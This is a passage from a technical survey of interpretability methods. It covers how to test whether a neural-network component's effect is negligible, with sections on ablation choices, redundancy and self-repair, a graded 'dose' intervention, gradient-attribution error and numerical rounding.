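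A coarser description doesn't resolve the conflict. Mahale's full statement had nine possible versions, so the rate of disagreement couldn't exceed 89%. The observed rate was 73%, which is 82% of that maximum. With only three layer bands, the observed rate fell to 57%, but the maximum fell to 67%, so the observed rate was 86% of the maximum. Disagreement fell mainly because there were fewer possible versions.

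Kappa's finer unit explains some of the difference. It compares circuits prompt by prompt, while Makou and colleagues' main evidence is average accuracy. Two circuits that each get 95% of prompts right can make almost entirely different mistakes, in which case they would count as interchangeable on average accuracy but not on kappa. The unit also matters within Makou and colleagues' study. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept all the outgoing edges of every component in a circuit than when they kept only the edges the search had selected, so the coarser test would have made poor circuits look complete.

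The two studies probably disagree mostly because they varied different things. Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed and changed the tokens. Mahale also changed the method, which caused nearly all the variation. In Mahale's study, fixing the random seed, which selects the prompts, lowered the disagreement between results only from 73.2% to 73.1%. Fixing the wording lowered it to 72.3%, and fixing the evaluation metric lowered it to 59.4%. Changing the inputs alone may therefore leave the conclusion much the same, as Makou and colleagues found, while changing the metric can reverse it. Mahale tested only one model and one task, and about half of the combinations yielded no circuit, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

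In both studies, a component can be missing from a circuit for reasons that have little to do with its effect. To decide whether a minor component does anything, a researcher should measure its effect directly and check how much the result depends on her choices.

### A procedure for a single component

1. Before running the ablations, write down the component, output measure, prompt templates, margin and main ablation. List the other settings that a competent colleague might defend, with a published source for each, as Mahale recommends. Also fix the rule that turns the numbers into a verdict.

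2. Check the code. Replacing the component with its own value should change nothing beyond rounding error. Ablating one head should leave the separate outputs of the other heads in its layer unchanged.

3. Run both mean and resample ablation on every prompt. Add counterfactual ablation if the prompts have natural edited versions, and zero ablation to see whether the component's average output matters. When comparing two conditions under resampling, use the same random replacement in both, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does, so that the draw doesn't add noise to the difference. Fit an optimal constant only if the other ablations exceed the margin, and test it on templates that weren't used to fit it.

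4. Bootstrap over templates. Draw whole templates with replacement, keep all the prompts belonging to each, and recompute the mean effect a few thousand times. The middle 90% of the results gives the interval for the equivalence test. With 100 resamples, only five would lie below its lower end, which is too few to place it accurately. The bootstrap standard error is also slightly too small when there are few templates, by about 3% with 20 templates and 11% with 5.

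5. Call the effect negligible only if the interval lies inside the margin for every ablation that the claim covers. This needs no correction for multiple tests, because all of them have to pass. Calling the effect nonzero because any one of several ablations detects it does need a correction.

6. Repeat the analysis with the alternative settings and report how many give the same verdict. If they disagree, the claim has to be narrower or the verdict has to be "not resolved". Suppose the margin is 0.01 nats and a head's interval runs from 0.001 to 0.006 under mean ablation, from −0.001 to 0.008 under resampling, and from 0.031 to 0.045 under zero ablation. The head's prompt-specific output is then negligible for this task, but an engineer who deletes the head should add its average output to a bias.

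## Whether a zero in a single ablation can hide a real effect

A single ablation can give an effect of exactly zero, with no measurement error at all, for a component that the network relies on. Suppose heads C and D both copy the same fact to the final position, and a later layer needs only one copy. With $k$ again 1 for a kept head and 0 for an ablated one, the average log-probability of the correct token, apart from a constant, is

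$$f=3\,\min(1,\;k_C+k_D).$$

One ReLU unit can compute this, because $\min(1,s)=1-\max(0,1-s)$. The network behaves like a logical OR, since the output is intact if C or D is present.

| Heads kept | $f$ | Effect of the ablation |
|---|---|---|
| C and D | 3 | none made |
| D only | 3 | 0 |
| C only | 3 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 3 nats |

Removing either head alone doesn't change the output on any prompt, so the signed mean, the mean absolute change and the KL divergence are all zero, and testing more prompts would give the same result. But removing both heads cuts the correct token's probability by 95%.

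The single-ablation result is still correct. C has no effect in the intact network, and deleting only C does no harm. The mistake is to conclude that C would also have no effect if other components changed, or to delete both heads because ablating each one alone had no effect. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace this mistake to the assumption that removing one component has the same effect whether or not another is present. They note that this assumption often fails in transformers, where heads share a residual stream and later components can compensate for missing ones.

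### The interaction term and the joint test

Let $\Delta_C$ and $\Delta_D$ be the effects of ablating each head alone, and $\Delta_{CD}$ the effect of ablating both. The interaction is the part of the joint effect that the single effects don't account for:

$$I=\Delta_{CD}-\Delta_C-\Delta_D.$$

The interaction also equals the effect of ablating C with D ablated, minus the effect of ablating C with D intact. For C and D it is $3-0-0=3$ nats. A positive interaction means that each head compensates, at least partly, when the other is removed. Heads P and Q from the earlier regression example have an interaction of −0.10, because removing both has no larger effect than removing either one. Adding their single effects would therefore count the same effect twice.

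To test for an interaction, the researcher runs every prompt four times (intact, without C, without D, without both), computes $I$ for each prompt, and analyzes the values as paired differences. If the effect of C has a standard deviation of 0.10 nats across prompts both with and without D, and the two effects are uncorrelated, $I$ has a standard deviation of 0.14 nats. Estimating $I$ as precisely as a single effect then takes twice as many prompts. A researcher who only wants to know whether she can delete both heads can run an equivalence test on $\Delta_{CD}$ instead of estimating $I$.

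Whether two ablations appear to interact depends on the scale of the output measure. Suppose each ablation alone halves the correct token's probability, from 0.8 to 0.4, and both together reduce it to 0.2. Their effects add exactly in log-probability. But if we measure probability, the separate losses of 0.4 sum to 0.8 while the combined loss is only 0.6, which looks like an interaction of −0.2.

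### Small effects that add up

Effects can also be individually negligible but jointly large without any interaction. If 20 heads each have the same effect as head A, 0.004 nats, each is well within a margin of 0.01, but deleting all 20 has an effect of 0.08 nats, eight times the margin. Twenty successful equivalence tests guarantee only that the total is below 0.2 nats, assuming the effects add. Dividing a total allowance among the heads, as the engineer did in the earlier example, would protect against accumulation but not against a pair like C and D.

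Ablating a group also makes small effects easier to detect. Head B's effect was only 0.8 standard errors from zero with 400 prompts. If 20 such heads have effects that add and vary independently across prompts, their total effect is 20 times as large as one head's, but its standard deviation is only $\sqrt{20}$ times as large. With the same 400 prompts, the group's effect would be 3.6 standard errors from zero. That result would show that the group has an effect, but not which heads cause it. A null result for the group is less informative about its members, because ten effects of +0.004 and ten of −0.004 also sum to zero.

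Small effects that add up across components are easy to miss when the test only records whether the answer changed. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed vision-language models pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour the object usually is. To answer "red", the model has to use stored knowledge instead of the picture. In Qwen-VL 7B, they found 21 heads that promote such answers. Removing all 21 at the last token switched the answer to the pictured colour in 145 of 212 examples (68.4%). In 85.5% of those 145, removing any one head alone did not change the answer. Removing the most influential head changed only 9.4% of the 212 answers. When the question was about the colour in the picture, removing all 21 heads changed only 2.4% of answers, so the ablation had not simply broken the model.

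Lietzow and colleagues describe this as redundancy. However, removing one head still lowered the logit advantage of the correct colour by 0.2 to 1.7, whereas C and D have single effects of zero. The result could also occur if the heads' effects simply add up. If the correct colour leads by 5 and each of 21 heads contributes 0.4, no single removal changes the answer, but removing all of them takes away 8.4. Comparing the group's effect on the logits with the sum of the single effects would separate the two explanations. The experiment does show that counting changed answers would have missed most of what these heads do. The problem is smaller in PaliGemma 3B, where one head accounts for about 60% of the group's effect.

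### Self-repair

Some networks compensate for a missing component, which makes its measured effect smaller than its contribution in the intact network. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) recounts how researchers discovered this. In 2022, Wang and colleagues mapped the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for indirect-object identification. When they removed the heads that copy the right name to the output, backup heads took over part of the job, and heads that had been suppressing the right name suppressed it less. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between whole layers of a larger model, Chinchilla 7B, and called it the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024) attributed this self-repair partly to the rescaling of the residual stream and partly to neurons that normally erase some of a head's contribution and stop when the head is gone. They concluded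 that the process is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that a component can have a real effect even when ablating it shows none. In their view, the compensating components already oppose the main signal in the intact network, in proportion to its strength, rather than responding to damage. Removing the signal therefore also removes the opposition. An ordinary ablation can't distinguish this from a backup that switches on, because it only compares the network with and without the signal, so they varied the signal's strength by degrees.

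The task is to say whether a statement is true or false. Each statement has a partner that differs only in the fact it asserts. The output measure is the average logit of words for the correct verdict minus the average for the wrong one, and the study used only pairs that the model gets right. In each of four language models (versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters), the study identified a "core" of one or two neurons. Replacing the core's activations with those from the partner statement lowers the measure by 53% to 57%.

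The strength of the core's signal is the dose, $\lambda$. If a core neuron's activation is $a$ on the statement and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m=(a+a')/2$, the researcher sets it to

$$a(\lambda)=m-\frac{\lambda}{2}\,(a'-a).$$

At $\lambda=1$ the neuron keeps its own activation, at $\lambda=-1$ it has its partner's, and at $\lambda=0$ it has the midpoint between them, which carries no information about which of the two statements the model is reading.

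Replacing a component's output with any constant is equivalent to applying some dose. The earlier head writes either 4 or 6. If each prompt is paired with one of the other kind, replacing the head's output with the mean, 5, is a dose of 0. Replacing it with 0 is a dose of −5 on prompts where it writes 6, and +5 on prompts where it writes 4. Zero ablation therefore exaggerates the signal on every prompt and reverses it on half of them. Mean ablation can also give extreme doses. If a pair's activations are 4.2 and 3.8 and the mean over the dataset is 4.5, the dose is 2.5 for the first statement and −2.5 for the second.

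### The dose law

With the core held at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contribution of one later component at a time. They replaced its activation with the one it has on the partner statement, where the core has the opposite dose, and recorded how far the output measure fell. A positive contribution supports the correct verdict and a negative one opposes it. Their law is that the contribution of component $r$ follows a straight line:

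$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\,\lambda.$$

The intercept $\text{own}_r$ is what the component contributes when the core is at its midpoint. The slope $\gamma_r$ is how strongly it responds to the core. A component with a negative slope is called a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is called a relay.

One neuron in Mistral's last layer, for example, has an intercept of −0.393 and a slope of −0.398. The line puts its contribution at −0.79 in the intact model, −0.39 with the core at its midpoint, and almost 0 with the core reversed. The intermediate value suggests that the neuron had been opposing the core all along and opposed it less as the core weakened. The contribution of a backup that switched on would stay level until the signal fell below some point and only then rise. Someone who compared only the intact and reversed states would see the neuron's contribution rise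 by 0.79 and might conclude that it had switched on as a backup.

The study covers 81 components downstream of the cores. Most are neurons, and the rest are single directions in the outputs of heads and MLP layers. Ahmad and colleagues used only the weights to choose them, picking ones that raise or lower the logits of words such as "true", "fake" and "wrong". After correction for the number of tests, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the remaining 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the threshold, so their slopes may still be nonzero.

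They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½. The predictions had a median error of 9% of each component's range and explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. Components whose input weights aligned more closely with the vector the core writes also tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

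This is good evidence that much of the apparent compensation in this task was already present as opposition before the intervention. The evidence for a straight line is weaker, because a component counts among the 68 if its slope differs from zero, and a curved or noisy response can also have a nonzero slope. For one of Qwen's 14 certified components, the line explains only 7% of the variance. For the most prominent counterweight in Gemma, the predictions at the half doses were off by up to 18 standard errors, though that was only about 7% of its range. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the half doses show a smooth response but don't rule out smooth curves other than a line. Most responses level off beyond a dose of −1, so the law covers only doses between −1 and 1, and zero ablation often falls outside that range.

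The evidence for the law also comes mainly from one task, measured at one token. The ratio of counterweights to relays depends on how the components were chosen, so it is weak evidence about networks in general. In three of the models, rescaling of the residual stream accounted for at most 4.5% of the changes. That bound applies to reversing the core's signal. According to the paper, it doesn't carry over to deletions, which shrink the residual stream more.

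For minor components, the size of the compensation matters more than its exact shape. After the core swap in Gemma, one counterweight neuron supplied the equivalent of 17% of the lost margin on true statements and 25% on false ones. If compensation is proportional to the signal, it shrinks small and large effects by the same fraction. A 25% reduction would bring an effect of 0.012 nats down to 0.009, inside a margin of 0.01, but the effect would reach zero only if compensation offset the component's entire contribution.

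### A small effect made of two large ones

A component can also look idle because the two terms of its contribution in the dose law cancel. In the intact model the dose is 1, so the contribution is $\text{own}_r+\gamma_r$, which can be close to zero even when neither term is. For example, a neuron in Mistral's layer 24 that raises the logits of words such as "incorrect" and "wrong" has an intercept of +0.095 and a slope of −0.093, which sum to about 0.002.

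| State of the core | Dose | Fitted contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | 0.002 |
| Midpoint | 0 | 0.095 |
| Partner's activation | −1 | 0.188 |

A researcher who tested this neuron only in the intact model would find almost no effect, and with a margin of 0.01 she could correctly call its effect there negligible. The graded intervention shows that the neuron pushes toward the verdict in response to information from elsewhere and against it in response to the core, by nearly equal amounts. Unit A's effects in the toy network also cancelled, but across inputs, so its mean absolute change still revealed them. This neuron's effects can cancel within each input, in which case the mean absolute change would be small too.

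Such close cancellation seems to be uncommon. Among the 68 components, this neuron is the only one with terms this large that nearly cancel. Most of the others with tiny contributions in the intact model have small intercepts and small slopes. But checking for cancellation takes little compute. A researcher who already knows one important component for a task can hold it at three doses and measure the effect of each apparently idle component at each dose. An effect that stays within the margin at all three doses is much better evidence of a minor role than an effect within the margin at only one.

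Components can also depend on more than one signal. Three of the four models have two core neurons, and Ahmad and colleagues state that at low doses, reversing both neurons together changes the later components by more than the sum of the changes from reversing each alone. Their results support this for Mistral. For Gemma, they report an average change of 0.43 from reversing both, slightly less than the 0.47 sum of the separate changes (0.34 and 0.13).

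### When removing the group also changes nothing

Researchers often follow a null result for a single component with a joint ablation, which sometimes gives a null result as well. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* reports such a joint null result for Geneformer's regulatory heads. It measures how well the model's attention predicts which genes respond when another gene is suppressed, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The baseline score was 0.704, and removing as many as 50 of these heads lowered it only to 0.701. Replacing the heads' attention with uniform attention gave 0.704 for the top 5 heads and 0.703 for the top 10, and zeroing the MLP outputs in layers 13 to 15 gave exactly 0.704.

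The study attributes this pattern to "distributed redundancy". The group ablations are evidence against backup within the group, because removing 50 heads together would also remove any backups among them. They don't establish whether components outside the group hold further copies or the heads contribute nothing to this score. The 50-head result is also inconclusive, with a drop of 0.003 and a p-value of 0.10. The score can register small losses, since it fell by 0.007 when 20 random heads were removed for comparison.

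Some of the zeros may have a simpler cause. The baseline of 0.704 equals the score the study reports for layer 13's attention alone. If the score comes from there, the zero for the MLPs in layers 13 to 15 is structural, because they all act after that attention and zeroing them could not have changed the score. The study did check that its interventions altered the model's internal states, but a structural zero is compatible with changes downstream of the measurement. In the same checks, removing the regulatory heads changed the model's logits 23 times as much as removing random heads, so these heads evidently affect the model's output, even if they don't affect this score.

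Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, draw a stronger conclusion from weaker evidence. They found a head in an image-recognition transformer that attends to text stamped in the corner of chest X-rays, such as hospital labels. By their criterion, it did so in 123 of 200 images. When they painted over the text with realistic tissue, the head's attention to the lungs rose by about half in those 123 images and stayed the same in the other 77. This is decent evidence that the text draws the head's attention.

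They then ablated the head in a transformer that diagnoses chest X-rays. The diagnosis changed in 4.9% of the 123 images in one group and 5.2% of the 77 in the other, and a test for a difference between the groups gave a p-value of 0.340. Ablating two more heads along with the first raised these figures to 9.8% and 11.7%, with a p-value of 0.532. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the second result rules out a weak signal and confirms that many components encode the text redundantly.

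If two components are redundant, like C and D, ablating both has a large effect that ablating either one alone does not. Here the joint ablation also failed to show the predicted difference. Further copies could exist in heads that nobody has ablated yet, but that hypothesis would explain any null result, so this null result is not evidence for it. The data are equally consistent with a classifier that has a head attending to the text but does not use it for the diagnosis.

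The test was also imprecise. A rough 90% interval for the difference between the groups, calculated from the percentages, is −5.6 to +4.9 percentage points for the single head and −9.4 to +5.5 for all three. Removing the heads could therefore affect the images with text considerably more or considerably less than the others. Both p-values concern this difference, not whether the heads have any effect. Removing the first head changed ten diagnoses, so its effect on the classifier isn't zero.

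It is also unclear whether the two added heads read the text. Muhumuza and Kalenzi picked them because their attention is concentrated, but neither puts more than about 9% of its attention on any one patch of an image, which they describe as comparable to many unfocused heads. A more informative experiment would start by painting over the text in the images. If the diagnosis doesn't change, there is no effect for redundancy to hide. If it does, the researcher can look for a group of heads whose removal makes the diagnosis insensitive to the text.

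Adding a component back can also give positive evidence of redundancy. With both C and D ablated, restoring C alone brings back the full 3 nats, although removing C alone does nothing. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, ran a similar test on directions in Gemma-2's activations that correspond to three styles of agreeing with the user. Adding eight directions to a neutral run recovered 98% of the shift in behaviour for flattery, 86% for warmth and 40% for avoiding conflict. Removing the directions from runs that showed the behaviour had an effect below 7%, on a scale where removing random directions is 0% and zeroing the whole layer is 100%.

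Jain and colleagues infer redundancy, and their case is stronger than one built on two null results because half of their evidence is a large effect. But the two percentages measure different things, since they scored adding the directions by the behaviour it produced and removing them by the KL divergence of the next token. Zeroing a whole layer can do enormous damage, so 7% of that damage may not be small. They also removed the directions only at the last token, so later layers could still read the instructions that produced the behaviour from the prompt again.

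### Choosing which groups to remove

GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, so a researcher can't test every group. If she wants to delete a particular set of components, she only needs to ablate exactly that set together. If the effect is within her margin, the set is negligible as a whole, whatever effects its members have separately. She can't conclude that deleting only part of the set is also safe, because in Hadad and colleagues' toy network, removing one component can change the output even though removing it with four others doesn't.

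If ablating a whole set of heads has too large an effect, a researcher can find the cause by splitting the set. Suppose 64 heads each show no effect when ablated alone, but ablating all of them does damage because of a single pair, C and D. She ablates each half of the set in turn. If neither half does damage alone, C is in one half and D is in the other. She then keeps the first half ablated and narrows the second from 32 heads to 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, checking each time whether the damage persists. These five steps identify D, and five more with only D ablated from the second half identify C. The search takes 13 ablations, including the first one of all 64 heads, while testing every pair would take 2,016. If there are several overlapping pairs, or many small effects that add up, the search takes longer and may not give a clear answer.

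If a researcher suspects that a component has backups, she can keep it ablated while ablating each of the others in turn. The components whose effects have grown compared with their single ablations are the likely backups. Gong and colleagues search for backups this way, according to Ahmad and colleagues. In a network with 144 heads, this takes 143 extra ablations per suspect. The weights can shorten the list of components to test, since those that respond most to a core neuron tend to have input weights aligned with what it writes. But this alignment is only a guide to their ranking, and it tracks their effects in the intact model about as well as it tracks their slopes.

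Lietzow and colleagues chose their groups by copying each head's activation between two versions of the question and keeping the heads with unusually large influence in both directions. Repeating the selection on four fifths of the examples gave the same group in 19 of 25 attempts. A rule like this finds heads that carry a lot of information, so it works poorly for finding groups of minor ones. Huang's precautions apply to any selection rule: the group should be chosen and tested on separate prompts, and compared with random groups.

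Random groups also allow a search when there is no hypothesis about which components belong together. A random group of 7 of the 144 heads contains any given pair only 0.2% of the time, so it would take about 1,470 groups to have a 95% chance of removing that pair together at least once. A group of 72 contains the pair 25% of the time, so 11 groups would be enough, but removing half of a model's heads usually does so much damage that the effect of losing that pair would be impossible to see.

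## Whether gradient attribution can resolve small effects

Exact ablation takes a lot of compute when there are many components. Méloux and colleagues count two model runs per edge for each prompt, or about 65,000 runs for a single prompt in GPT-2 small. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2023, uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once instead of ablating each component. It is useful for finding components with large effects, but a small estimate is weak evidence of a small effect unless the researcher can also bound the estimate's error.

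### The estimate and its error

Let $a$ be a component's activation on some prompt, $r$ the value that would replace it, and $\delta=r-a$ the change. If $M$ is the output measure as a function of this activation alone, the exact effect is $\Delta=M(a)-M(r)$. Taylor's theorem expresses $M(r)$ through the derivatives of $M$ at $a$:

$$M(r)=M(a)+g\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta+\Phi.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, or slope, at the intact activation. The Hessian $H$ contains the second derivatives, which describe how the slope changes, and $\Phi$ contains everything of higher order. The effect is therefore

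$$\Delta=\underbrace{-\,g\cdot\delta}_{\text{estimate }\hat\Delta}-\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta-\Phi.$$

Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term of the Taylor expansion, which is the gradient times the change in activation. One backward pass gives the gradients for every component, so the compute required hardly depends on the number of components.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse the dropped terms. Their result implies that

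$$|\Delta-\hat\Delta|\le\tfrac12\,|\delta^{\top}H\delta|+\tfrac{L}{6}\,\|\delta\|^3,$$

where $L$ limits how fast the curvature changes between $a$ and $r$. To call an effect negligible from attribution alone, the researcher needs $|\hat\Delta|$ plus this bound to be below her margin. An estimate of 0.001 nats with a possible error of 0.05 establishes nothing at a margin of 0.01.

Averaging over more prompts doesn't help if the errors are consistently in the same direction. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, measured the errors of attention-head estimates on one set of prompts and used them to correct the average estimates on another. On factual completion, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models, so most of that error was evidently a persistent bias.

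### A large effect with almost no gradient, and the reverse

Suppose an attention head chooses between two positions, one of which holds the answer. The softmax gives the answer's position a weight of $\alpha=1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is its score minus the other position's, and the head raises the correct token's log-probability by $\alpha$ nats. An earlier component raises $s$ from −2 to 8. In the intact network, $\alpha$ is 0.9997, and the softmax is saturated, so a small change in $s$ barely changes $\alpha$. Gradient attribution multiplies the slope, $\alpha(1-\alpha)=0.000335$, by the change of 10 in $s$, which gives an estimated effect of 0.003 nats, well inside a margin of 0.01. But ablating the component lowers $\alpha$ to 0.12 and reduces the log-probability by 0.88 nats.

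*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that a position with a small attention weight $w$ gains a large weight only after the attention scores change by about $\ln(1/w)$. For a weight of 0.000335, the change has to be about 8. The gradient at the intact activation contains almost no information about what happens after a change that large.

Attribution can also give a nonzero estimate when the true effect is zero. Suppose the output is $M=0.2\,a(1-a)$ nats and the ablation changes $a$ from 1 to 0. The output is 0 at both values, so the true effect is zero. But the slope at $a=1$ is −0.2, so gradient times activation gives an estimated effect of −0.2 nats.

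| Method | Saturated softmax | Curved function |
|---|---|---|
| Exact ablation | 0.880 | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 0.003 | −0.200 |
| Attribution plus the second-order term | 0.020 | 0 |
| Average of the gradients at both ends | 0.527 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, ten steps | 0.884 | 0 |

Adding the second-order term makes the estimate exact for the curved function, because that function is quadratic. For the softmax, the corrected estimate is still 44 times too small. The smallest valid $L$ is about 0.0145, which allows the remainder to be as large as 2.4 nats, so the error bound shows that the estimate may be unreliable but is otherwise uninformative.

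In a real network, the researcher doesn't know $L$ either. Zhang and Wang estimated it from the curvature at three points between the two activations. The resulting bound on the remainder held for 82% of the component–prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. Because the bound failed for 18% of the pairs in GPT-2, it can't certify that an individual component is negligible.

Another objection to the second-order correction is that it usually takes more compute than ablating the doubtful head. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes for each head and prompt, while an exact ablation takes one forward pass.

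### Integrated gradients, edges and AtP*

Integrated gradients replaces the slope at one point with the average slope along the straight path between the two activations:

$$\Delta=\int_0^1\nabla M\big(r+t(a-r)\big)\cdot(a-r)\,dt.$$

This is exact for a smooth $M$, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice, the researcher evaluates the gradient at a few points, and in the softmax example ten points give an estimate within 0.004 nats. Even a single gradient is more accurate when taken at a well-chosen point. *Whose Effect Is It?* finds that gradients at the midpoint come close to the exact effect of swapping a whole activation vector. When its data include every swap in both directions, the usual endpoint gradients have about twice the error, with the opposite sign.

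Edge attribution patching applies the first-order estimate to connections. It multiplies the change in the sending component's output by the gradient with respect to the receiving component's input, and one backward pass provides the gradients for every edge. One variant interpolates between the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts and averages the gradients over the interpolated inputs. This keeps compute low, but it changes all the components together, so even with infinitely many interpolation steps, the result may not equal the effect of changing one edge alone. Another variant interpolates the activations themselves.

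In 2024, Kramár and colleagues introduced AtP*, a variant of attribution patching designed to miss fewer components. For queries and keys, the vectors from which a head computes its attention scores, AtP* recomputes the softmax with the replaced values instead of relying on its slope. This would fix the softmax example. For components whose direct effect and effect through later layers nearly cancel in the gradient, AtP* blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. A sampling check then ablates random groups of the remaining components to bound the probability that a large effect is still undetected.

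Zhang and Wang object that such fixes address curvature at the component, while most of the error comes from how the network responds further downstream. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Their objection is convincing for MLP neurons, where they made the comparison, but it less clearly applies to AtP*'s softmax correction, which replaces an approximation with an exact calculation.

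### Agreement with exact ablation

How well gradient attribution works depends heavily on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared it with exact activation patching in two models that control robots. The rank correlation between the two methods was 0.97 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.10 in π0.5, which is indistinguishable from zero.

An attribution method's accuracy on components with large effects is weak evidence of its accuracy on components with small ones. Zhang and Wang report their main accuracy figures for the five components with the largest exact effects, and give the error as a percentage of the range of effects. For indirect objects in GPT-2, the error was 18% with attribution patching and 3% with ten-step integrated gradients. If the effects span 0.4 nats, an error of 3% is 0.012 nats, which exceeds a margin of 0.01 nats.

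Integrated gradients helped much less with factual recall. In Gemma-2-2B, it reduced the error only from 52% to 41%, and a second-order correction in five steps also left an error of 41%. The two methods approximate the same integral in different ways, so their errors would probably differ if the only problem were too few steps. The gap between the estimates and the exact measurements may also have another cause.

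Zhang and Wang also compared the rankings of all heads. Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.35 to 0.72. At 0.35, attribution puts two randomly chosen heads in the right order about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure mostly reflects minor heads, because if 20 of 144 heads matter, 74% of all pairs contain none of the 20.

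Attribution worked better for the strongest heads. For indirect objects in GPT-2, it recovered 19 of the 20 heads with the largest effects. It missed head 11 in layer 4, which ranked seventh by exact effect but 27th by attribution, because its estimate was 4.4 times too small.

Zhang and colleagues provide the best indirect evidence on weak components. They studied Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons in each MLP layer. Starting with the neurons with the largest estimates, they replaced estimates with exact effects until the summed error in a layer fell to 1% of the summed effects. This took 32 neurons for subject–verb agreement, 2,416 for indirect objects and 5,664 for factual completion. So on the factual task, the error was spread over thousands of neurons with small estimates. Many of the errors on a given prompt also had the same sign, which lets small errors add up. For example, if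 14,000 estimates are each off by 0.00001 nats in the same direction, their sum is off by 0.14 nats.

A correlation calculated only among weak components would be a more direct test of whether gradient attribution can resolve small effects, but such figures seem hard to find. Without them, a high overall correlation is no reason to trust the small estimates.

### Rounding as a second floor

Rounding error limits exact ablations too. Language models often run in one of two 16-bit formats, bf16 or fp16. The gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size:

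| Format | Significant bits | Gap near a logit of 20 | Gap near a log-probability of −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 8 | 0.125 | 0.016 |
| fp16 | 11 | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| 32-bit | 24 | 0.000002 | 0.0000002 |

Suppose an ablation changes a logit of about 20 by 0.004, and the software stores the logit in bf16. The measured change will be exactly zero on about 97% of prompts and 0.125 on the other 3%. Over thousands of prompts, the average can still be accurate. With eight prompts, there is a 77% chance that the measured change is zero on all of them.

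Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *HydraHead* when they replaced most of the attention heads in Qwen3-1.7B with a mechanism that uses less compute. To decide which heads to keep, they measured how much each one contributed to finding facts in long texts, using eight pairs of prompts per task. They report that fp16 preserves the ranking of heads, while bf16 can give indistinguishable scores to heads that contribute different amounts. The gaps in the table make this plausible.

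Tan and colleagues also consider attribution patching accurate enough to rank the top heads but not to measure absolute effect sizes. They cite Nanda's 2023 post for this and acknowledge that they didn't validate attribution for their own purpose. If they are right, attribution isn't accurate enough for an equivalence test, which compares the absolute size of an effect with a margin.

Rounding can also make attribution worse. In bf16, the saturated attention weight of 0.9997 rounds to 1, so software that computes the slope as $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ from the stored weight gets exactly zero, even though the component's true effect is 0.88 nats.

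Rounding in 32-bit arithmetic can matter when effects are tiny. Zhang and colleagues reduced the average error in Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26%, measured against exact effects in 32-bit precision. The reduction was 10% to 23% when they recalculated the final scores in 64-bit precision. All the effects on a prompt are measured against the same intact run, so a rounding error in that run's score shifts every effect by the same amount. This may partly explain why their errors share a sign.

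The same prompt can also give slightly different outputs from run to run. The GPU rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result, and GPU software may change that order when the batch size changes. If the researcher runs the intact network on single prompts and the ablated one in batches of 32, some of the difference between their outputs may come from the batch size rather than the component.

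She measures this floor by repeating the earlier check of replacing the component with its own value, using the same code and batch sizes as for the ablation. Any difference from the first intact run is numerical noise. If the largest difference over 1,000 prompts is 0.02 nats, a change of 0.01 nats on one prompt can't be distinguished from noise. For a mean effect, random noise only widens the interval, but a bias in the repeated runs shifts the estimate, so it has to be small compared with the margin.

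Part of the experiment is worth repeating in 32-bit or 64-bit precision, because two identical runs can agree exactly and still contain the same rounding error.

### Screening first, then ablating a sample of the rest

Attribution can still save most of the work if exact ablations check it:

1. Estimate the effect of every component by attribution.
2. Ablate the components with the largest estimates, on fresh prompts.
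3. Ablate a random sample of the remaining components and count how many have effects above the margin.

Suppose there are 10,000 features. The researcher ablates the top 200 and a random 300 of the other 9,800. If 3 of the 300 have effects above the margin, she estimates that the screening missed about 98 features, with a 95% interval from 20 to 284. If none do, the rule of three still gives an upper limit of about 98. This takes 500 ablations per prompt instead of 10,000. If some sampled features remain unresolved, counting them all as misses gives a cautious upper figure.

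The components with the largest estimates can't replace the random sample, because their errors aren't typical. Zhang and colleagues made 256 exact measurements per layer, some on components sampled equally from eight groups ordered by estimate size and the rest on the components with the largest estimates. They then shifted all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error, which produced the 17% to 26% improvement over checking only the largest estimates. When they instead calculated the shift from the largest estimates, the error rose in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled in two of them. A sample of 32 or 64 was enough to estimate the median, but finding out how many components the screening missed takes a larger sample.

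A random sample gives a rough estimate of how many components the screening missed, but it doesn't identify the missed components outside the sample. If misses are rare, the sample will probably include none of them. For example, if only 5 of the 9,800 features have large effects, a sample of 300 has a 14% chance of including any of the 5.

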